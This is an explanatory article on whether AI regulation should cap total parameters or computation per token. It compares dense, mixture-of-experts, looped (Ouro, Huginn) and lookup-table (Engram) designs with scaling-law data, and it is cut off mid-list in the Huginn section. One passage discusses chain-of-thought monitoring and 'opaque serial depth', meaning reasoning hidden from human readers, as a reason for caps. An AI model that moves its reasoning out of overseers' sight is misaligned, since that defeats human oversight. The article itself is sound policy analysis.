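# Limiting AI models by parameter count or by computation per token

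## What a parameter limit and a per-token compute limit each restrict

A parameter cap limits how many numbers a large language model stores, while a per-token compute cap limits how much arithmetic it performs on each piece of text. For years the choice between them hardly mattered, because in the standard design one quantity determined the other. In some newer designs it doesn't, so a model can be well under one limit and still exceed the other.

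### Tokens, weights and the forward pass

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 3, a family of Google models with openly downloadable weights, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 entries, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The model first looks up each token in a table called the embedding, which holds a vector, or list of numbers, for every vocabulary entry. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward step transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, another matrix turns the vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the program uses those scores to pick the next token. The computation from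 embedding to scores is called a forward pass. To write a paragraph, the program appends each new token to the text and runs another pass.

Most of the work inside a block consists of multiplying vectors by grids of learned numbers. These numbers are the weights, or parameters. Training sets them, and in ordinary use they stay fixed afterwards. Four terms describe how a model uses them:

- Total parameters: all the distinct weights a model stores, whether or not a given token needs them.
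- Active parameters: the distinct weights that take part in processing one token.
- Block application: one run of one block. A block that runs four times during a pass gives four applications.
- FLOP per token: the floating-point operations, that is, single additions and multiplications, in one forward pass for one token.

The active parameter count includes each distinct weight once, even if the weight acts four times on the same token, while the FLOP count includes all four uses. Unlike a limit on per-token compute, a limit on active parameters therefore doesn't restrict how many times a model reuses each weight.

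### Counting the operations

Take a matrix that turns a vector of 2,048 numbers into another vector of 2,048 numbers. It holds about 4.2 million weights. For each weight the chip carries out one multiplication and one addition, so the whole step costs about 8.4 million operations. The same rule of two operations per weight appears in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research institute that tracks AI trends. Summed over the network, it gives:

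FLOP per token ≈ 2 × (weights, each counted once for every use) + attention term

The attention term exists because comparing a token with earlier tokens takes arithmetic that involves no weights. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues, gives the term as 2 × layers × context length × width, where context length is the number of tokens in the window and width is the length of the vector. That figure applies to a token halfway through the window, and it doubles for the last token, which draws on everything before it.

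How much attention adds to the computation per token depends on the length of the text. According to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, attention in a transformer of typical shape takes as much computation as the weight multiplications once the context reaches eight times the model's width. For a width of about 8,000, that is about 64,000 tokens. Attention's share is therefore negligible in a short conversation, but not when a model works through a whole code base.

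Training a model takes about three times as much computation per token as using it. Both require a forward pass, which takes about two operations per weight. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how the prediction error would change with each weight and with each layer's inputs. The calculation for the inputs lets the backward pass continue into earlier layers. Each of these two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, which brings the total to about six operations per weight for each token. This gives the standard formula for training compute, C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

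A dense model uses every layer weight exactly once for every token, so its parameter count N gives both its stored size and its FLOP per token, which is 2N. Together with the number of training tokens D, N also gives the training compute. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) accept the total parameter count as a reasonable relative estimate of computation only for plain transformers.

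Researchers studying scaling laws did not agree on whether N, the parameter count, included the embedding. Kaplan and colleagues left it out because the resulting laws were cleaner, while Chinchilla, another influential study of the period, counted all parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes this difference. The embedding is awkward for any cap because it takes up storage, but looking up a row requires no arithmetic. It accounts for 302 million of the 1 billion parameters in the smallest Gemma 3 model and about 5 per cent of the parameters in the largest. A parameter cap that doesn't specify whether the embedding counts would therefore be vague mainly for small models.

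Computation can't be estimated from N alone when a network uses some weights more than once or not at all. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, reuse weights by applying each small filter at many positions in a picture. By Epoch AI's formula, a layer of 16 filters with a total of 2,000 weights, applied at 200 × 200 positions, takes about 160 million operations, or 80,000 per weight. Epoch AI therefore restricts the factor of two to networks without parameter sharing.

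Some language models now do less computation per parameter than a dense model, and others do more. A mixture-of-experts model (MoE) has a router that sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks, so any one token uses only a small share of the weights. A looped model runs the same block of layers several times for each token, which is a form of weight sharing. In the formula for training compute, 6ND, N becomes the number of active parameters for an MoE, and for a looped model each looped weight counts once per pass through the loop. For example, training a model of 2.6 billion parameters, looped four times, on one trillion tokens takes about 6.2 × 10²² FLOP. Using 2.6 billion for N, without counting the loops, would give only 1.6 × 10²² FLOP.

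### Three models with nearly equal compute

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe and release Ouro 2.6B, a looped model that runs its stack of layers four times. At two operations per weight on each pass, its 2.6 billion weights require about 21 billion FLOP per token. This slightly overestimates the compute, since the embedding is outside the loop.

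Gemma 3 12B is a dense model with 10.8 billion parameters in its language layers, 1.0 billion in its embedding matrix, and 0.4 billion in an encoder used only for images. Processing text takes about 24 billion FLOP per token if the embedding matrix is counted once, for the scoring step at the end.

The third design is an MoE from Google DeepMind. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) specified it in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* to try out a calculator that needs only an architecture, not trained weights. Each layer has 64 experts and sends each token to 8 of them. They give 91.32 billion total and 11.42 billion active parameters, which makes about 23 billion FLOP per token. The active figure is exactly one eighth of the total, which must be slightly too low because every token uses all the attention weights and the vocabulary matrix. Counting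 those in full would bring it nearer 12 billion, if the attention layers have the usual shape, but the comparison would still hold.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters (text) | Uses of each active layer weight per token | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 2.6B | 2.6 billion | 2.6 billion | 4 | about 21 billion |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12.2 billion | 11.8 billion | 1 | about 24 billion |
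| DeepMind's illustrative MoE | 91.3 billion | 11.4 billion | 1 | about 23 billion |

The three models' compute figures are within about 15 per cent of one another, but their stored sizes differ 35-fold. A parameter cap of 10 billion would admit Ouro and exclude the other two, while a cap of 20 billion would also admit Gemma. A per-token compute cap hardly separates the three, since they all pass at 25 billion FLOP and all fail at 20 billion. A compute cap can also admit a model with more stored parameters while excluding one with fewer. An ordinary dense model with 5 billion parameters needs about 10 billion FLOP per token, so a cap of 15 billion FLOP would admit it and exclude Ouro, which stores about half as many weights.

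These figures hold for short texts. Ouro runs its 48 layers four times per token, for a total of 192 attention steps, while the MoE runs its 28 layers once. Both have a width of 2,048. At a context length of 16,384 tokens, the attention term from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* adds about 13 billion FLOP per token for Ouro and about 2 billion for the MoE. This brings their totals, which were nearly equal, to roughly 34 billion and 25 billion. Gemma 3's attention compute scales differently because five of every six layers attend only to nearby text. A per-token compute cap therefore means little unless it specifies the context length at which it applies.

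Researchers disagree about how much the simple estimate misses in practice. Abnar and colleagues regard six operations per active parameter per training token as a good estimate for MoE models. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that this systematically undercounts because it ignores operations that involve no parameters. The models in its main test grid used 7 to 17 operations per active parameter, so at the upper end the estimate would capture only about a third of the computation. But these were small training runs with a window of 8,192 tokens, and attention takes up the largest share of computation in narrow models with long windows. The error should be considerably smaller for a wide model.

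Some measuring software counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which would halve every figure in the table, so a legal text would have to specify which count it uses. The figure of 21 billion for Ouro assumes four passes through its loop. Ouro can leave the loop early when a learned gate indicates that further passes are unnecessary, so an easy token may need less computation.

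FLOP per token also does not fully determine what a model costs to run. In a lecture on the Dwarkesh podcast, Reiner Pope, who heads the chip start-up MatX, separated the time a chip spends on arithmetic from the time it spends fetching weights from memory. Arithmetic time depends on the number of active parameters. When a provider serves many users at once, fetching time depends on the total number of parameters, because the users' tokens together use nearly all the experts. Pope's example was DeepSeek V3, a Chinese MoE with about 37 billion active and 700 billion total parameters. Wan and colleagues draw a similar distinction, using FLOP per token as a proxy for computation, active parameters for weight access, and total parameters for storage.

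### Why restrict either quantity

One reason to limit a model is to restrict how much it knows. A model can't work out the founding year of a minor museum from general principles, so it knows the year only if it has stored it, which takes up capacity. Zhu and colleagues measured a capacity of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, with or without looping. At that rate, Ouro could hold at most about 650 megabytes of facts, and the MoE could hold about 23 gigabytes if the same rate applies to its experts.

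Evidence from full-scale models also supports this. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on 1,400 factual questions in seven grades of obscurity. Among 93 open models of known size, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. Among MoE models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters did (R² of 0.67 against 0.41, where 1 is a perfect fit). Li also found that newer models recall no more facts for their size than older ones, although small new models match large old ones on reasoning tests. If that holds, a parameter cap would limit stored knowledge for longer than it would limit skill. The work comes from a single author at a company, Pine AI, and the fit is loose enough that a size inferred from a score can be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. A parameter cap also doesn't restrict knowledge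 that a model looks up, so a small model with a search engine could still find the museum's founding year.

A second motive is to limit reasoning that nobody sees. Many models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read or scan this text for signs of trouble. Computation inside a single forward pass leaves no such text. A per-token compute cap limits the amount of this hidden computation, but it counts operations the same way whether they run in parallel or in sequence. Neither cap measures serial depth, the longest run of operations in which each must wait for the one before. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the part of it between two points people can read, such as written tokens, opaque serial depth. Ouro performs 192 successive block applications and the MoE performs 28 at nearly equal FLOP per token, which suggests how widely opaque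 serial depth can vary.

A per-token limit also doesn't restrict the number of tokens. Under a cap of 25 billion FLOP per token, a model may use 2.5 trillion operations on an answer of 100 tokens, or 2.5 quadrillion on an answer of 100,000. Abnar and colleagues describe longer output as a way to add computation without adding parameters. This is a large loophole if the cap is meant to limit what a model can achieve in total, but longer written reasoning may be welcome if the only concern is unseen reasoning. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the safety group Redwood Research, hold that ordinary written reasoning of any length does not raise opaque depth, since people can inspect every token. Their rule is permissive, however, because it treats tokens as readable based on how the developer trained the model, even if the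 text has since become garbled.

Others might want a limit to make models easier to inspect. Researchers who reverse-engineer a network have to explain what its parts do, and fewer weights should mean fewer parts. This argument is plausible for dense models but weaker for others. In a model that reuses weights, a weight applied four times to a token may play a different role each time. In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert that is idle on one prompt may determine the answer to the next, so inspectors can't ignore it even if the model uses few FLOP per token.

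Finally, a law that applies only to powerful models has to define which models it covers. Total parameters and FLOP per token are convenient measures because a developer can calculate both from the design before spending anything on training, and an inspector who has the model file can count the weights. Neither requires people to agree on a test of ability first. But neither measure depends on how long the model was trained. A design that needs 24 billion FLOP per token in use needs about 72 billion per token in training, or 7.2 × 10²² FLOP over one trillion tokens and 1.1 × 10²⁴ over fifteen trillion. Both size caps would treat these two models as identical, while a threshold in training compute could cover only the one trained for longer.

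## Mixture-of-experts models: many parameters, little computation per token

A mixture-of-experts model can store twenty times as many weights as it uses on each token. Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, has 1.05 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them on each token. It needs about 98 billion FLOP per token, at two operations per active weight, while a dense model of the same size would need 2.1 trillion. Most frontier developers now use this design, so the choice between a parameter cap and a per-token compute cap matters most for the largest models.

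### How a token reaches its experts

The parallel sub-networks in an MoE layer are called experts, and each is a feed-forward network like the single one in a dense layer. The router is a small matrix with one row per expert. When a token's vector h arrives, the layer takes four steps:

1. It multiplies h by the router matrix, which gives one score per expert.
2. It selects the k experts with the highest scores and skips the others.
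3. It converts the k scores into shares that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total.
4. It runs the selected experts on h and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its share.

Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, write the result as:

y = Σ gᵢ(h) · Eᵢ(h), summed over the k selected experts

Here Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(h) is its share. If k is 2 and the two best scores are 2 and 1, the shares are 0.73 and 0.27. For each skipped expert, the layer computes only the score for this token. The next MoE layer has its own router, which makes a new selection.

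Many designs add one or more shared experts, which process every token and so always count towards the active parameters. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Ant Group's Ling team, describes shared experts as the place for knowledge common to all inputs. The study's standard test model had 64 routed experts per layer, of which four ran for each token, plus one shared expert.

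Routers tend to overuse some experts unless the developer intervenes, and an expert that rarely receives tokens learns little. Developers can add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) mainly uses another method, giving each expert a bias that rises when the expert receives too few tokens. The bias affects which experts the router selects, but not how heavily their outputs are weighted when they are summed.

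### The best design for a fixed training budget

Abnar and colleagues, at Apple, set out to find the best balance between stored parameters and computation per token when the training budget stays the same. They trained MoE language models on parts of RedPajama, a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, at five budgets between 3 × 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP. The models varied in total size and in sparsity, which they defined as the share of experts that a token skips:

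S = (E − K) / E

If a layer has E experts and K of them run for each token, its sparsity S is (E − K)/E, the share of experts that are idle. The share of idle parameters in the whole model is somewhat lower than S, because the attention weights are always used. The experiments covered seven levels of sparsity, from zero (a dense model) to 98 per cent. DeepMind's illustrative MoE has a sparsity of 87.5 per cent.

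For each budget, they fitted a smooth surface that gives the loss for any combination of total parameters and sparsity. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. At every budget, as sparsity rose, the best total parameter count went up, the best active count went down, and the loss of the best model fell. Much of this follows from the formula for training compute. With fewer active parameters, each training token takes less computation, so the same budget covers more tokens, and the additional inactive weights give the model the capacity to learn from them.

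They then fitted a single law for the loss L, in which N is the total parameter count and D the number of training tokens. With their coefficients, rounded, it reads:

L = 16,612 / N^0.596 + 5,456 / D^0.395 + 0.460 × (1 − S)^0.167 + 17.26 / [(1 − S)^0.160 × N^0.160] + 0.94

The first term shrinks as a model stores more parameters, and the second shrinks as it trains on more text. The third shrinks with sparsity. In the fourth, the two exponents are almost equal, so the denominator is close to the active parameter count raised to the power 0.16. The last number is a floor that no amount of scale removes. Some values from the law show how the terms trade off, with the active count approximated as (1 − S) × N:

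| Total parameters | Sparsity | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0 | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.57 |
| 0.5 billion | 0 | 0.5 billion | 40 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.57 |
| 5 billion | 90% | 0.5 billion | 40 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.34 |
| 25 billion | 98% | 0.5 billion | 40 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.25 |
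| 5 billion | 0 | 5 billion | 40 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 2.27 |

With a fixed training budget, the two dense models here have the same loss, but storing ten times as many weights lowers it by 0.23. A further fivefold increase lowers it by only another 0.09. The row at 98 per cent sparsity is the least certain. Abnar and colleagues left all their models at that level out of the fit and used them to test the law. It explained 68 per cent of the variation among those models, compared with 99 per cent among the models used for the fit.

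The result changes if the total parameter count is fixed, as it would be for a developer building up to a parameter cap. More sparsity then reduces the active parameters without adding storage, and beyond some point the loss gets worse. For models of up to about 500 million parameters, Abnar and colleagues found that a dense design was best for most training budgets. The best sparsity rose with total size. For a given total size, however, it generally fell as the training budget grew. One passage in their discussion states the opposite, but the main analysis and the appendix both support this finding, and Sarkar and colleagues read the result the same way. A developer who reaches a parameter cap and still has money for training therefore has a reason to make the model denser, which raises its FLOP per token.

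Tian and colleagues measured the advantage of MoEs by dividing the training compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss by the compute an MoE needs. They trained more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters and found that this ratio rises as the share of active experts falls and as the training budget grows. From these trends they predicted a ratio above seven for one design, which they then built. This model, Ling-mini-beta, has 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters. After training on the same one trillion tokens, it slightly outperformed a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters, which needs about seven times as much computation per token. Testing a prediction on a new model is stronger evidence than a fit to existing data, but this test covers only one pair of models.

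### Repeated text and real clusters

Abnar and colleagues trained their models on more tokens whenever each token took less computation. Developers can do this only while they have fresh text, and many already train on some of their data more than once. To test how repetition affects MoEs, Jha and colleagues trained dense models and MoEs with 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters. The largest MoE had 8.5 billion parameters in total. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per active parameter, but the text ranged from entirely unique to a small sample repeated hundreds of times.

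Eight repetitions of the training text did almost no harm to the dense models, but the MoEs began to get worse at four. The MoEs still had the lower loss at up to 16 repetitions, while at 32 the dense models did. The pattern was much the same for web pages, code, scientific papers and encyclopedia text. Total parameters determined how badly a model overfitted, that is, memorized its training text at the expense of its performance on new text. The clearest evidence came from a dense model with 200 million parameters. Its losses under repetition fell between those of two MoEs with 158 million and 244 million total parameters, although both MoEs had only 80 million active parameters.

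Jha and colleagues suggest that this happens because routers settle on their choices early in training, so each expert sees nearly the same small portion of the text on every pass. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, helped considerably. With enough dropout, MoEs beat dense models even beyond 64 repetitions, but no method fully made up for the shortage of text. A shortage of data therefore reduces the benefit of idle weights but doesn't necessarily eliminate it.

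Hardware also limits how sparse a model can usefully be. Sarkar and colleagues at Amazon fitted their own scaling law to about 150 training runs with up to 79 billion total parameters. When they counted only FLOP, the loss kept falling as models became sparser, up to the sparsest designs they tested, in which 98.5 per cent of parameters were idle. (They count idle parameters, whereas Abnar and colleagues count idle experts.) They then modelled training time on actual machines. A large MoE spreads its experts over many chips, so tokens have to travel to the chips that hold their experts and back. Small experts also make poor use of a chip's arithmetic units. On 512 chips, the sparsest design in one comparison took 1.7 times as long per useful operation as the densest.

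With this delay included, the best design was less sparse. In an example with 32 Nvidia B200 chips running for five days, the cluster couldn't finish the training that the FLOP-only calculation recommended for any design above 96 per cent sparsity. Choosing a design to suit the cluster lowered the predicted loss by 0.031. Over a range of cluster sizes and training times, the best sparsity was roughly 91.5 to 96.3 per cent, or 12 to 27 stored parameters for every active one; Mistral Large 4 has 21 for every active one. Four real training runs, the largest with 250 billion total parameters, confirmed the predicted order of hardware efficiency. The evidence on loss is weaker, because the loss curves of the two leading designs nearly coincided by the end of training.

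Wan and colleagues arrived at a similar figure without modelling a cluster. Among their models with equal FLOP per token, the loss barely changed between 18 and 25 total parameters per active parameter. But they kept 288 experts in every MoE layer and changed the ratio by shifting computation between attention and experts, so their highest ratios left little computation for attention. Their optimum is therefore compatible with the finding that adding experts keeps helping. Three of their configurations used almost identical FLOP per token but had total parameter counts ranging from 5.3 billion to 10 billion, a difference that a cap on computation per token wouldn't capture.

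### What the idle experts add

Two models with the same loss can have different strengths, and researchers have asked whether extra experts mostly store facts. An early study, *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024), found that adding experts kept improving performance on memorisation tasks, while performance on reasoning tasks levelled off and fell behind that of dense models with the same total parameters. A parameter cap would create the same comparison, which puts MoEs at a disadvantage because the dense model uses far more computation on every token.

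Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) separated the quantities more carefully in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*. They trained a large family of 16-layer MoEs, each on the same 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer, 2 to 16 of them active. They tested the models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. They tested reasoning with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and GSM-Plus, a harder variant.

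As Nakamura and colleagues added experts, their models' training loss fell steadily, and so did errors on TriviaQA and HellaSwag. Performance on the mathematics problems improved at first and then declined, even though training loss was still falling. Models with more active parameters performed better at their peak. Among models with equal training loss, those that ran more experts per token did better at mathematics. At small active counts, sparser models were still better on all four tests, but at larger counts the best design for mathematics was denser.

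This supports the view that memorisation depends on total parameters and reasoning on FLOP per token, as does Li's finding that total parameters predict factual recall better than active ones do. But the decline in mathematics may partly reflect a shortage of training data rather than a weakness of sparse models, and that part should shrink with longer training. Every model saw the same amount of text, so each added expert reduced the number of tokens per parameter. Nakamura and colleagues found that reasoning peaked at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for 125 billion tokens, while memorisation kept improving below that ratio. Mistral Large 4 would need 21 trillion tokens to reach the same ratio.

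Ling-mini-beta fits this explanation. It was trained on about 57 tokens per total parameter and performed about as well as a dense model that uses seven times as much computation per token. An overall result across many tests can hide a weakness in one of them, but a large, general loss of reasoning ability would very likely have lowered it noticeably.

Researchers also disagree about whether a sparse model can make up the difference by writing out more reasoning. Abnar and colleagues found that sparse and dense models with equal loss did equally well on most tasks, but that denser models did better on reading comprehension, the main exception. They suspected that the sparse models did too little computation per token, and they tested whether longer answers would help. Using models from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 series on GSM8K, they varied the length of the worked examples in the prompt, which changed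 the length of the models' answers. Accuracy rose roughly in line with answer length. The dense model with 14 billion parameters went from 20 to 70 per cent, and the one with 0.5 billion went from 1 to 5 per cent. The only MoE in the test gained more accuracy per additional word than would be expected of a dense model with the same number of active parameters.

Nakamura and colleagues found a less encouraging result. They gave their models more computation when answering, and separately trained them further with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method widely used to improve reasoning. Neither step removed the sparser models' disadvantage. Their evidence on this point is stronger than that of Abnar and colleagues because they compared a family of models built the same way. Abnar and colleagues had only one MoE, and its training may have differed from that of the related dense models. Longer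 answers raise MoEs' accuracy, but there is little reason to expect them to eliminate the disadvantage.

### Engram: parameters in a lookup table

An expert still has to perform arithmetic with its weights when the router selects it, while a lookup table only retrieves stored values. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) present Engram, a module from the Chinese company DeepSeek that stores learned vectors for short sequences of tokens. They argue that much of language consists of fixed patterns, such as names and stock phrases, and that an ordinary transformer uses several of its early layers to piece these together each time they occur, but a table can supply the result directly.

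Suppose the model has just read "New York City". Engram first merges variants of a token that differ only in details such as capital letters, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 entries by 23 per cent. It then feeds the last two tokens ("York City") and the last three ("New York City") separately to several hash functions, simple formulas that turn a sequence into a row number. There are too many possible sequences for each to have its own row, so unrelated ones sometimes share a row. Using several hash functions makes it unlikely that two sequences will share all their rows. Engram joins the vectors from these rows into one long vector e.

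The stored vector is the same whatever the rest of the text is about, so the model needs a way to ignore it when it doesn't fit. Engram multiplies e by two learned matrices to produce a key and a value. It compares the key with the token's current vector, which already contains information from earlier text, and calculates a gate between 0 and 1:

gate = σ( norm(h) · norm(key) / √d )

Here h is the token's current vector, d is the number of entries in h, norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the value by the gate, smooths the result over neighbouring tokens, and adds it to h. Only a few layers contain the module. Each token retrieves the same number of rows however large the table is, so adding rows increases total parameters but not FLOP per token.

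Cheng and colleagues tested how to divide a fixed number of idle parameters between experts and table rows, using models with 5.7 and 9.9 billion total parameters, about a tenth of them active. At each size, they kept total parameters and FLOP per token constant. The loss followed a U-shape at both sizes and was lowest when 75 to 80 per cent of the idle parameters went to experts and the rest to the table. At the larger size, this division lowered the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109. A model with only 40 per cent of its idle parameters in experts matched one with no table. With an even smaller share for experts, the table began to displace computation that the model needed.

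They also added rows without removing any experts. They attached tables of up to 13 billion parameters to an MoE of about 3 billion parameters, 568 million of them active. The loss fell along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and they reported no sign of levelling off in the range they tested.

For the main comparison they built a model of 27 billion parameters with Engram and an MoE of the same total size and the same FLOP per token without it. The Engram model scored higher on all the reported tests:

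| Test | What it covers | Gain from Engram (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | academic and professional knowledge | 3.4 |
| CMMLU | the same, in Chinese | 4.0 |
| BBH | varied reasoning problems | 5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | school science questions | 3.7 |
| HumanEval | short programming tasks | 3.0 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 2.4 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 2.2 |

In a test that requires finding several facts hidden in a long text, the score rose from 84.2 to 97.0. Among the shorter tests, reasoning scores rose the most, which is surprising for a module that only stores patterns. Cheng and colleagues argue that because the table supplies names and phrases already assembled, the early layers can start on the actual problem, and the network behaves as if it were deeper. They support this by examining what the intermediate layers represent. This evidence is indirect but consistent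 with the scores.

The result weakens the case for a strict division in which parameters hold facts and computation does the reasoning. It doesn't overturn the findings of Nakamura and colleagues, because the two 27-billion-parameter models had the same number of weights. Reasoning improved when some experts were replaced with a component that needs less computation and is better suited to fixed phrases. The test labels also deserve some caution. Cheng and colleagues count ARC-Challenge as general reasoning, while Abnar and colleagues list it under world knowledge. Nakamura and colleagues treat HellaSwag as a test of memorisation in their analysis but describe it as commonsense reasoning in their methods.

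Other groups have built similar memories. *NGM* (2026) lists several, including Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which also uses hashed token sequences with a gate, and SCONE, which uses an additional transformer to produce the stored vectors. NGM itself builds vectors for short sequences from a finished model's existing token embeddings, which adds a form of memory without a new table, extra parameters or training.

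### What each cap would do to sparse models

A parameter cap counts all of a model's experts, including those that are idle for a given token. A cap of 10 billion parameters would exclude Ling-mini-beta but admit the dense model of 6.1 billion parameters that performs about as well. A cap of 5 billion FLOP per token would admit Ling-mini-beta, which needs about 1.7 billion, and exclude the dense model, which needs about 12 billion. Neither cap would distinguish between Cheng and colleagues' two models of 27 billion parameters, although one scored five points higher than the other on BBH.

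A cap on computation per token would also encourage developers to add experts. In the scaling law from Abnar and colleagues, adding experts lowers the loss while FLOP per token and training compute stay roughly the same. The router's computation grows with the number of experts but remains a small part of the total. Experts within a layer run in parallel, so adding them doesn't lengthen the sequence of steps before the next token. The cap would therefore still restrict unseen reasoning that depends on many steps, but it would leave stored knowledge almost unrestricted. It would also become easier to work around as training budgets increase, because the advantage that Tian and colleagues measured grows with the budget.

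A parameter cap would instead encourage developers who could afford the extra training to choose dense models. With 5 billion total parameters and 40 billion tokens, the same law gives a loss of 2.34 for the sparse model and 2.27 for a dense one, which uses ten times as much computation per token. Choosing the dense model would be harmless if the cap were meant to limit what a model remembers, but counterproductive if it were meant to limit unseen computation.

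Lookup tables make the wording of a parameter cap more important. An Engram table is a kind of embedding, so a cap that excluded embeddings could exempt 100 billion parameters or more. Cheng and colleagues count the table but not the vocabulary embedding, which is the more sensible rule for a cap as well. Deciding what to count would still be difficult, because a table of learned vectors in slow storage has much in common with an external database, which a parameter cap wouldn't cover.

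Even without a cap, unused experts take up memory. At two bytes per weight, Mistral Large 4 takes up 2.1 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a provider needs at least 15 chips to hold the weights, not counting space for users' text. A dense model with the same 49 billion active parameters would take up 98 gigabytes and fit on one chip. About 2 terabytes of the MoE model's weights are unused for any given token. The provider can't easily move these weights to cheaper storage, because the router selects experts only when the token reaches their layer, and a busy service needs nearly all the experts at any moment.

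Engram avoids most of this cost. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the system can compute them before the forward pass begins and fetch the rows while the chip works on earlier layers. Cheng and colleagues moved a table of 100 billion parameters, about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, into the ordinary memory of the host computer and lost less than 3 per cent in speed. Common phrases account for most lookups, so a provider could keep the rows for those phrases in fast memory and leave the rare ones on disk. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes placing the tables in a pool of memory outside the chips to reduce hardware costs further. The price of chip memory currently gives developers a reason to limit the number of experts, but it would give them little reason to limit the size of a table like this.

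## Huginn and Ouro: few parameters, used several times per token

A looped model is the opposite of an MoE, since it stores few weights and uses most of them several times for each token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish et al., 2025) describes Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. With 32 passes through its loop, Huginn needs about 100 billion FLOP per token. Mistral Large 4 needs almost the same amount but stores 300 times as many weights. Huginn would fall well under a parameter cap of 10 billion. How much that matters depends on what the repeated passes add to the model's knowledge and reasoning.

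### Weight sharing before Huginn

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) replaced the transformer's stack of distinct layers with a shared block that the model applies repeatedly to every token's vector. More passes add depth without adding parameters. Before each pass, the model adds a signal for the token's position and the pass number, so the same weights can have different effects in early and late passes.

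The Universal Transformer was tested on bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of questions about short stories. After training on all 20 together, it got 0.5 per cent of the answers wrong, while a standard transformer got 22.1 per cent wrong. However, the standard model overfitted at every size tried. The result therefore shows that sharing can help a model learn a procedure from limited examples, but not how a shared block compares with distinct layers when text is plentiful.

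*ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) applied weight sharing to BERT, a Google model that processes text but doesn't generate it. The ALBERT model uses the same weights in every layer and has a smaller embedding than BERT. ALBERT-large has 18 million parameters, compared with 334 million for BERT-large. The smaller embedding accounts for about 27 million of the difference, and weight sharing for nearly all the rest.

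Reducing the parameter count didn't reduce the computation, because both models still run 24 layers of the same width. The FLOP column below covers only the layers, at two operations each time a weight is used. The score is the average of five language-understanding tests.

| Model | Parameters | Layers run | Width | FLOP per token | Training speed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 334 million | 24 | 1,024 | 0.6 billion | 1.0 | 85.2 |
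| ALBERT-large | 18 million | 24 | 1,024 | 0.6 billion | 1.7 | 82.4 |
| ALBERT-xlarge | 60 million | 24 | 2,048 | 2.4 billion | 0.6 | 85.5 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 235 million | 12 | 4,096 | 4.8 billion | 0.3 | 88.7 |

ALBERT-large trained 1.7 times as fast as BERT-large, probably because the chips had fewer weight updates to exchange. The best ALBERT model, ALBERT-xxlarge, has 30 per cent fewer parameters than BERT-large but does about eight times as much arithmetic. Even when Lan and colleagues trained the two models for about the same time, ALBERT-xxlarge scored 88.7 and BERT-large 87.2. A parameter cap of 300 million would have allowed ALBERT-xxlarge but excluded BERT-large, which scored lower and does less arithmetic.

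Lan and colleagues also measured the effect of sharing by itself, using 12-layer models. Sharing all layer weights lowered the average score from 81.6 to 80.1. Sharing only the feed-forward weights lowered it by 1.4 points, while sharing only the attention weights did not lower it. The experts in an MoE are also feed-forward networks, so evidence from both designs suggests that distinct weights are most valuable in that part of the layer.

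Interest in weight sharing declined as models grew, according to Zhu and colleagues, and later returned as a way to save memory. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) describes a 2025–2026 revival of designs that apply one shared block recursively.

### How Huginn works

Huginn doesn't loop its whole stack. It has two entry layers, a core of four layers that it repeats, and two exit layers. To process a text, it takes five steps:

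1. The entry layers turn the tokens into a set of vectors, e.
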